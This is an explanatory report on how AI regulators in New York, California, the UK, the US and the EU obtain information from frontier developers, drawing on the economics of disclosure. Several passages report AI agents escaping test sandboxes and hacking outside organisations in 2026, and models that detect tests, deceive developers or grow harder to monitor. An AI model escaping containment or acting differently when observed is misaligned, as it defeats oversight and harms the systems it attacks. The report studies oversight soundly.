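# How AI regulators can keep the capacity to act over frontier developers that know more than they do

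## What does a regulator of frontier AI need in order to act?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Their main products are foundation models, each trained on a very broad body of data and then used for many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier" only for foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design a biological weapon and a model that evades human control by deceiving people. They admitted that the definition was not precise enough for a regulator to apply.

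US state legislators have since settled on thresholds for training compute and developer revenue, which are easier to measure. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same two thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But computing power is only a rough measure of capability. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance, so a dangerous model could in principle fall below the compute threshold.

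### What a regulator would want to know

A regulator would want to know what a developer's models can do, what stops people from misusing them, how the company uses them itself, and what has gone wrong.

Capabilities are hard for even the developer to know, because dangerous ones can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Safeguards include controls on what a model will do for its users and security around its weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Internal use matters because a company can use a model for its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and an official who watched only the products on sale would miss this.

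Incidents are the most concrete of the four. New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers death or injury resulting from tampering with a model's weights, theft of them, or loss of control over a model; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only the deception case can warn an official before harm has happened, so one who hoped to learn from near misses would need to know about more than the incidents on this list.

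Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, considered self-regulation by developers an important first step but unlikely to be enough. They wanted governments to be able to see into the development process and make companies comply with safety standards. Not every listed author endorsed every claim, and none spoke for an employer.

### Which public bodies are involved

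Some public bodies that deal with frontier developers are regulators, and others only test models. They are easy to confuse because the testers are often more prominent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, but it has no power to demand a model from a developer or to delay a release. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed in February 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes AISI's purpose as monitoring risks and notes that the government declined at the time to regulate the development of frontier AI.

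Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, on the June 2025 renaming, lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of capabilities that bear on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In autumn 2026 the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has not been a regulator under any of these names.

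The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has legal powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models.

New York's regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 it will apply the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. DIGIT can write detailed rules and can fine a large developer that fails to register. The state's attorney general takes more serious violations to court, and in November 2026 she set up a unit to do so (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

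California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the oversight role to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance to otherwise similar duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). States don't need a federal statute to enact these laws, but Congress could pass one that overrides them. The Trump administration has promoted a comprehensive federal law in place of a patchwork of state ones, according to Mondaq.

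### Seeing, judging, intervening, lasting

A regulator has the capacity to act if it can find out what a firm is doing, judge it and intervene to change it, and can still do all three after technology and politics have shifted.

Seeing, judging and intervening closely resemble the parts of an older account of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts this account, in which an outside body can observe an agent's conduct, require the agent to justify it, and impose consequences. Lasting is a separate need because a body may be able to do all three one year and not the next.

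**Seeing** means having access to information. For example, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it requests. DIGIT therefore sees the developer's summary of the developer's own assessment.

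**Judging** means telling whether information is good news or bad, and officials who cannot do this get little use from what they receive. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press an example for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of steps without further prompting, has to book a flight. Older tests checked only whether it had booked the right one. An agent could pass and still have made a serious mistake on the way, which an evaluator would find only by going through every step. There is still no standard process for doing this, and a regulator who received a pass mark from an older test might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

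**Intervening** means changing what a firm does. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for a bigger company. The money alone is unlikely to change a large developer's behaviour. Bad publicity, or the prospect of a second case, may have to be the stronger deterrent.

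CAISI's troubles illustrate what **lasting** involves. One director left within days of his hiring in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and by November the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department's line of command. Critics feared political influence over the unit's findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, but on either view its future depends on the goodwill of one administration.

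*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, published by Public.Law, requires large developers to pay the running costs of DIGIT, New York's AI office, in proportionate shares. This should make the office less dependent on annual budget negotiations, though it is too new for anyone to know. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, and existing staff of the financial regulator did the preparatory work until then, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

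A body can be strong in some of these parts and lack another entirely. AISI, for example, may judge a model expertly but have no way to stop its release. A state office that can penalise a developer may have no one who can understand the technical evidence.

### Three obstacles

The most familiar obstacle is information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows things about its systems and conduct that the regulator does not know and cannot easily check. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined how far outsiders could use public sources alone to detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They found that this was partly feasible, but that many of the most informative traces were proprietary, such as internal logs and telemetry (the automatic record of what a system does while it runs).

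A law could in principle force a company to hand over its logs. Rost argues that this would still leave a gap in what a regulator knows about the most capable models, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this. If he is right, the developer itself may not know how its model behaves when nobody is testing it. His broader argument rests on six cases that he rated alone, and he presents the patterns he found as hypotheses. Even if he is right, requiring companies to disclose information is still useful for facts they do know, such as whether they had a security breach last month.

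A regulator's understanding of a product can also go out of date in the time it takes to pass a law and bring it into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December and signed a substantially amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. That is about eighteen months from the first vote to the first legal duty, which is not slow for legislation. Kapoor's flight example shows how products can change over a similar period. Evaluators built their methods for models that give answers, and companies are now selling agents that take actions. New York's legislators seem to have anticipated some of this, since Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements without a new statute.

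Companies can also move staff, computing or products out of a regulator's reach, an option known as exit, and the threat alone may be enough to make officials hesitate. How much this matters depends on what the jurisdiction has to offer. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the UK lacks both the direct influence of the US over the AI industry and the market power of the EU. A law can make exit harder by covering products offered in the jurisdiction, even if the company is based elsewhere. New York's act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, regardless of where they have their headquarters. A developer that closed its Manhattan office would still be covered if it kept offering its model to New Yorkers.

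### Informal arrangements

Governments have learned much of what they know about frontier models without any law requiring its disclosure. An informal arrangement is a practice between a government and a company that no law requires or enforces, such as a voluntary testing agreement, a pledge or a regular private meeting.

In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, Helmke and Levitsky (2004) identified four ways that informal rules such as these interact with formal ones. An earlier version of the article (Helmke and Levitsky 2003) derives the four from two questions. The first is whether the formal rules work, meaning that officials routinely enforce them and people comply. The second is whether the people who use the informal rule want roughly what the formal rules are meant to achieve.

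If the formal rules work and people want what they should deliver, an informal rule is *complementary*. It fills gaps in the formal rules, as the US Senate's unwritten customs do when they help it get through its business. If people want what the formal rules should deliver but those rules do not work, the informal rule is *substitutive*. In Mexico in the 1990s, the electoral courts lacked credibility, so officials of the government and an opposition party settled disputed elections through gentlemen's agreements. People who want something different from what the formal rules produce may break them outright, or they may follow the letter of the rules but violate their spirit, which Helmke and Levitsky call *accommodating*.

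Helmke and Levitsky were describing shared rules that are usually unwritten and arise outside official channels, whereas an AI testing agreement is often a document signed with a government department. The distinction between complement and substitute still applies.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The state also needs people who can assess these frameworks, so it has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will help DIGIT review the frameworks and will also evaluate AI systems independently. If developers let the centre examine more than the law requires them to show, they would fill a gap in a working legal regime.

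The United States has a voluntary safety pact instead of a federal law on frontier models. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact. By November, the Associated Press reported, his administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did.

A substitute can be temporary. Helmke and Levitsky treat the Mexican agreements as a "way station" that served until the electoral courts became credible, and they expect substitutes to fade as formal rules grow stronger. But they also observe that accommodating arrangements can dampen demands for change. An AI pledge might have a similar effect on legislators who would otherwise have acted. The British government set up AISI in 2023, and a new government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced AI development, but Ritchie and colleagues found in July 2025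 that it had yet to do so. This record is consistent with such an effect, but equally consistent with ministers who worried about economic growth and would have waited in any case.

Regulators need evidence on whether informal arrangements add to legal powers, replace them or delay them. Helmke and Levitsky propose comparing outcomes under the same formal rules with and without the informal arrangement. Clean comparisons of that kind will be rare because there are so few developers and regulators. A more practical test is what officials can do when a company refuses a request. DIGIT will be able to invoke its statute and turn to the attorney general, while CAISI can only repeat the request.

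## What do developers know that regulators do not, and why do they not simply tell?

Economists and legal scholars have long studied why power companies, drug makers and polluters tell their regulators some things and withhold others. Most of their explanations are based on what a firm stands to gain or lose by disclosing information. But a firm can only disclose what it knows, so this section starts with the kinds of knowledge that a regulator of frontier AI might lack.

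### Hidden information, hidden action and shared ignorance

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005), a survey of research on regulated industries, distinguishes hidden information from hidden action. **Hidden information** is something the firm knows about its situation that the regulator does not. For an electricity company it might be the cost of generating a unit of power, and for a frontier developer it is what a model can do. **Hidden action** is something the firm does that the regulator cannot see. The survey's example is how hard managers work to cut costs. In frontier AI it would be how carefully staff tested a model and how securely they contained it during testing.

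A test result can depend on both the model's ability and how hard the testers tried. A regulator who receives only a low score on a hacking test cannot tell whether the model is bad at hacking or staff spent an afternoon on a test that a determined attacker would spend a month on.

**Shared ignorance** is what neither the regulator nor the developer knows. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court ordered disclosure. Disclosure helps much less with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The classic economic models assume that the firm knows the truth and only needs a reason to tell it, so they are little help in this case.

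### Paying for the truth

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a regulator who has to set a monopolist's price without knowing its costs. If the regulator covers whatever costs the firm reports, the firm will exaggerate them. The paper's solution is to make both the price and a subsidy depend on the report, in such a way that the firm does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying.

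A simplified version with two possible costs shows how this works. Suppose that a unit costs the firm either $6 or $10 to make. When the firm reports $10, the regulator orders 100 units and pays $10 for each. A firm whose real cost is $6 could claim that it was $10 and pocket $4 on each unit, or $400. It will admit to the lower cost only if the regulator lets it keep at least that much:

price of the truth = (high cost − low cost) × output ordered from a firm that reports high costs

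The regulator can bring this price down by ordering less from a firm that reports high costs. At 60 units, the low-cost firm gains only $240 by lying, so $240 is enough to keep it honest. But if costs really are high, consumers go without 40 units that were worth making. How much output the regulator should cut depends on how much weight it gives the firm's profit. Armstrong and Sappington write the regulator's aim as S + αR, where S is the benefit to consumers, R is the firm's profit and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar of benefit to consumers, and the regulator has no reason to cut output. The lower α is, the more output the regulator will give up to avoid overpaying.

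Audits can make it less expensive for a regulator to get the truth from a firm. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) derives an optimal policy in which the regulator audits the firm when it reports high costs, and orders a refund if costs turn out lower than the report implied. The regulator audits only the reports that the firm could profit from falsifying. For a frontier developer, these would often be claims that a model lacks some dangerous capability or that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive. A developer has less reason to claim falsely that its model has a dangerous capability, although it might do so to impress investors.

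AI regulators do not pay developers subsidies, so they cannot buy honesty in this way. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem when no money can pass between regulator and firm. They find conditions under which the best policy is a price cap, a single ceiling that applies whatever the firm says about its costs. A ceiling would suit an AI regulator because it does not depend on the developer's word. But while anyone can observe a price, a ceiling on, say, how much a model may help with making a pathogen requires a test, and the developer usually runs it, so it can again act in ways the regulator does not see.

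### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, gave a reason to think that a regulator might not need to pay firms for information. Suppose a firm can stay silent but cannot lie, and can prove anything it discloses. Imagine developers whose safeguards deserve a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, in equal numbers. The regulator at first assumes that a silent developer has the average score, 2.5. Developers that score 3 or 4 therefore benefit from proving their scores, and do so. The regulator now knows that the remaining developers score 1 or 2, and lowers its estimate for them to 1.5. Developers that score 2 then prove their scores too. Only those that score 1 stay silent, so the regulator can infer their score.

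At each step, a firm discloses if its quality is higher than the average of the firms that stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if disclosure costs the firm little, outsiders can check what it discloses, everyone knows that the firm has the information, and the audience is suspicious of silence and can act on that suspicion.

In frontier AI these conditions are often missing. Outsiders can't always repeat a developer's tests, so publishing a good result does not prove that it is true. Disclosing the details of a safeguard may also help a competitor or someone who wants to defeat it.

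The most serious gap is that the regulator may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how American agencies get information from industry, point out that a silent firm may be uncooperative or may have nothing to report. An agency that punishes silence can therefore be accused of unfairness. They add that firms may prefer not to find out about a problem if knowing would bring pressure to make costly changes. A developer that never tests whether its model can help to make a weapon has no bad result to conceal. Requiring every developer to run a particular test and keep the result would close this gap, because everyone would then know that a silent developer was withholding a result.

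### Why candour today can be costly tomorrow

A firm may also keep quiet about good news. Coglianese and colleagues observe that the more a regulator learns about what individual firms can do, the better it can design and justify stricter requirements later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose that a developer shows officials that it can run a thorough month-long safety test for $15 million. It gains $20 million in goodwill and government contracts. The officials then make the test compulsory, and the developer expects to pay for it once a year for the next four years. It would have been better off saying that such tests were not yet practical. Ignoring interest, a firm in this position stays silent whenever

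one-off gain from disclosure < yearly cost of the new requirement × number of years it lasts

Here that is $20 million against $60 million.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes similar behaviour among AI developers. They resist written triggers that would commit them to act when a model reaches some threshold, because vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Mengesha argues this from developers' incentives and does not measure what they do. The resistance is not total, since Mengesha also credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards.

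A regulator could counter the ratchet by promising not to use what it learns to tighten the rules. Armstrong and Sappington count the ability to make long-term commitments among the main influences on how best to regulate a firm. But a regulator of frontier AI can hardly promise to leave its requirements alone while the technology changes this fast, and nobody should believe such a promise. It can more credibly promise leniency for past violations. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted data on air pollution from large livestock farms, it reportedly offered amnesty for any violations that the monitoring equipment revealed. The farmers still had to worry about future rules, but not about being fined for what the equipment found.

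Some firms want what they disclose to lead to stricter rules. Coglianese and colleagues note that a rule that adds $10 to one firm's cost per unit can help that firm if it adds $20 to its competitors' costs. A developer that already has strong security might be happy to tell officials how little that security costs.

### Fines, detection and confession

A firm that has broken a rule faces a simpler sum. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, someone commits a harmful act if the benefit is at least as large as the expected penalty:

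b ≥ p × s

where b is the benefit, p the probability of being caught and s the penalty.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover can save $300 million by hiding a fault in a model. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $150 million, so the developer gains by hiding the fault. The fine deters only if the chance of detection is at least 20%, which brings the expected fine to $300 million. Doubling the fine would halve the detection rate needed. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would not deter this developer even if detection were certain, because the fine is far smaller than the $300 million saved.

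Kaplow and Shavell then let the offender confess in return for a reduced penalty, r. The offender confesses if r ≤ p × s, where p is the chance of detection and s is the full penalty. If the chance of detection is 20% and the full fine is $1.5 billion, the developer would confess for any reduced fine of up to $300 million. Setting the reduced fine at $300 million makes breaking the rule no more attractive than before, because the developer now pays for certain what it previously expected to pay on average.

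When offenders confess, the authority saves the money it would have spent investigating them, and offenders who dislike risk benefit from exchanging an uncertain penalty for a certain one. A regulator of frontier AI would probably care more about hearing of a fault while there is still time to limit the damage.

Leniency depends on the threat of detection, because a developer with no chance of being caught will confess only if confessing carries no penalty. Some laws strengthen the incentive to confess by punishing concealment separately. Kaplow and Shavell mention the American law on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring a fine or prison on top of any penalty for the release. They assume that an investigation always establishes whether the offence took place, which is optimistic for a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

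### What the fine leaves out

A developer caught hiding a fault may lose customers and government contracts as well as paying the fine, and a regulator might bar its model from the market. If these losses came to $3 billion in profit, a 10% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the developer, even if the fine were only $1 million. The threat of losing reputation and market access can therefore provide much of the deterrence of a large fine, as long as the public or the regulator finds out.

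But the same losses can discourage confession. Let L be the damage to the developer once the fault is known. A developer that confesses pays r + L, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay p × (s + L). If the chance of detection is 20%, the fine is $1.5 billion and the damage is $3 billion, keeping quiet costs $900 million on average. Confessing costs at least $3 billion even if the regulator waives the fine, so no discount on the fine would persuade this developer to come forward.

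Confidentiality changes the result. If the developer could report privately and lose only $500 million from damage to its reputation, it would confess as long as the reduced fine was no more than $400 million. The regulator could also make concealment more damaging than the fault itself, so that a developer caught hiding a fault would lose far more than one that admitted it.

Repeated dealings also discourage lying, because a company that expects to need an official's trust for years has a reason not to risk it on one lie. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that a firm can build credibility by occasionally volunteering information that counts against it. Officials are then more inclined to believe the firm when it says a proposed safeguard is not feasible. A regulator who catches a firm in a deception can retaliate later by examining its applications more closely or answering them more slowly.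 These incentives are weak if the firm expects the agency to be gone in two years.

### Why officials rely on informal contact

Coglianese and colleagues treat silence as something an industry's firms have to maintain together. Once one firm reveals how dangerous a product is or how cheaply it could be made safer, the regulator can use that information against all of them.

The simplest illustration has two firms that each get a payoff of 10 if both keep quiet. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0, and if both talk they get 6 each. Neither gains by talking first, so they stay silent. Suppose instead that one firm has a cleaner technology and would get 11 by talking alone. It will talk whatever its competitor does. The competitor expects this and talks too, because it would get 4 by talking and 0 by staying silent. A regulator can produce the same result by rewarding the first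 firm to speak. If that firm's payoff from talking alone is 9, a reward worth 2 is enough to make it talk.

In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, propellants that damage the ozone layer. The S.C. Johnson Wax Company then announced that it would stop using them, and officials learned that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and had much less to lose than its competitors.

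Competitors can retaliate against a firm that cooperates with regulators. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after the company cooperated, competitors sometimes tried to hold up its new construction projects. Employees who talk to regulators can lose their jobs and struggle to find another in the industry.

They compare six ways of getting information: making a decision such as a product approval conditional on disclosure, compulsory reporting, rewards, voluntary requests, formal hearings and committees, and informal contact. They rate only informal contact highly both for finding firms that are already willing to talk and for giving reluctant firms a reason to. A telephone call costs almost nothing, competitors need not know about it, and the official can ask follow-up questions. Officials can reward a helpful firm by telling it about their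 plans, and punish an unhelpful one by not returning its calls.

In their account, compulsory reporting is weaker than it looks because officials have to know what to ask for and can seldom tell whether an answer is complete. When the EPA offered an amnesty to companies that had failed to submit legally required studies of toxic substances, they handed over 11,000. Some companies said the rules had been unclear, which may be true, but the agency had still gone without the studies.

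The most detailed example is the US Food and Drug Administration's investigation of cigarettes in the 1990s. Its laboratory spent weeks looking for evidence of added nicotine and found nothing useful. The agency, which had no general power to demand documents, learned much more from current and former tobacco employees and from patent applications in which the companies boasted of their control over nicotine levels. It also had no authority to inspect factories, and nobody on the team had been inside a cigarette plant until the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show officials round one.

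Coglianese and colleagues doubt that the factory visit was strictly voluntary, since Philip Morris probably hoped to prevent or soften regulation. Informal contact also makes formal powers more effective, because officials who have received a private tip know which documents to demand. Coglianese and colleagues recommend that regulators try informal approaches first and compel disclosure when they cannot find a willing source or the matter is urgent.

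Their evidence consists of cases, legal analysis and anonymous interviews, and the ratings are their own judgements. They also cite a study by William West of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before adopting them. Informal political processes accounted for changes to fourteen, while new facts submitted in public comments substantially influenced only one. This fits their view that the important exchanges happen in private, but West would have found much the same if companies had applied pressure in private meetings. They accept that risk, and suggest publishing records of private contacts after three to five years.

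Unlike most of these industries, frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. This makes confidentiality harder to protect, because a company that receives a surprisingly well-informed question from a regulator can guess who supplied the information. But an official who wants to know whether a safeguard is practical has only a few developers to ask, and needs to find only one that would benefit from saying yes.

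### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of AI agents' hacking ability when the agents escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to press coverage and a technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

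For a week after the attack ended, neither OpenAI nor outsiders knew who had carried it out, because neither had seen the containment failure behind it. OpenAI therefore did not know what it had to confess. During that week, a reduced fine would have made no difference, and neither would a law requiring OpenAI to report whatever it knew. A regulator that depended on OpenAI would have heard about the break-in later than anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement. Better monitoring inside the company would have shortened the delay. An official with the authority to take a victim's report to each developer and ask it to search its logs might also have done so. This is a version of the cross-checking between sources that Coglianese and colleagues recommend.

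More familiar problems followed once OpenAI knew. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had carried out the outside investigation unpaid and without all the relevant files, using $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. In his view, outsiders still did not know how deeply the attack had reached into OpenAI's own systems. If this one panellist's account is accurate, OpenAI controlled information that the investigators needed but could not demand.

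The other incident concerned OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, between ten and forty days after OpenAI knew.

The second delay is the kind that the economic models address, because one side knew and the other did not. OpenAI may have feared bad publicity or stricter rules, or it may have needed time to establish what happened before alarming a foreign government. The dates alone do not show which. In July the victim had already gone public, so OpenAI could expect questions whether or not it came forward. It had far less reason to expect discovery in the Australian case if the authorities there had not noticed the access themselves. The theory suggests that a developer in that position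 loses little by waiting unless a deadline applies and someone can check.

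## Which laws oblige developers to give regulators information, and what do they leave out?

Some laws now set reporting deadlines for frontier developers, and a few let officials check what they receive. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and test its models. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

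### The EU's powers, step by step

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026.

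Enforcement normally begins with a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request can cover the documents a company must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess whether the company complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of up to 60 experts can also propose a request if at least a third of its members agree, but the AI Office may refuse.

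Coglianese and colleagues found that compulsory reporting requires officials to know what to ask for. The Commission faces the same problem because it must specify what information it wants.

The AI Office can then test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It has to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

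How much access evaluators get depends on a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces. Evaluators can ask for the model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and alter the model's state while they interact with it. They can have all the access the company gives its own employees, and more. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could see which questions the evaluators were asking, work out what they suspected, and prepare the model for the next round.

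A model may still behave differently when it detects a test, as Rost objects, but evaluators who can alter the model's state have more ways to check for this than evaluators who can only send it prompts.

If the Commission wants a company to change something, it turns to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
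- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission's power to request compliance under the EU AI Act does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission must therefore evaluate a model before it can make the developer reduce a systemic risk. Restricting or withdrawing a model does not require an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act could let the Commission withdraw a model with less groundwork than it needs to order a risk reduced, though a court would probably ask why the milder measure would not be enough.

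A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter.

The last step is a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Article 101 applies the same maximum to companies that refuse to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those refusals. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

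All this could easily take more than a year. The Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has made a preliminary finding that the company has broken the act and there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, adds that detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company that declines to sign, as Meta had when Christoph wrote in May 2026, must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does.

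Signing the Code mainly changes how closely the AI Office scrutinises a company. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines say that signatories will receive more trust, while other companies should expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. It does not say that these commitments will always reduce the fine, and a company that signed the Code and then ignored it might struggle to argue for a reduction.

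Until August 2026 the AI Office could deal with developers only informally, so the Code partly substituted for powers the Office did not yet have. It now supplements a law with penalties, which makes it *complementary* in Helmke and Levitsky's sense. But the reward for signing has a drawback for the regulator, because the signatories include several of the companies with the most capable models, and officials most need to ask detailed questions about these companies.

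### What the Commission has done with its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission privately about their models' hacking incidents before these became public, officials said on 31 July 2026 (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission did not gain the power to compel developers to give it information until 2 August.

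The first formal requests followed in late August, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people and AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

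The Commission sent separate formal requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or not answered its informal enquiries.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety requests had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. In November she said the August request had gone to all the main AI companies, so it is unclear whether any leading developer was left out. If one was, the Commission relied on informal conversation instead of a legal demand, and it gave up the penalties for misleading answers, which appear to apply only to formal requests.

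OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the summer's incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relayed the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, but Constantin's outlet had not independently verified it.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar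 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel had discussed the same problem, along with models escaping human control, at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. If monitoring gets harder, officials can learn less from a developer each year even if it answers all their questions honestly.

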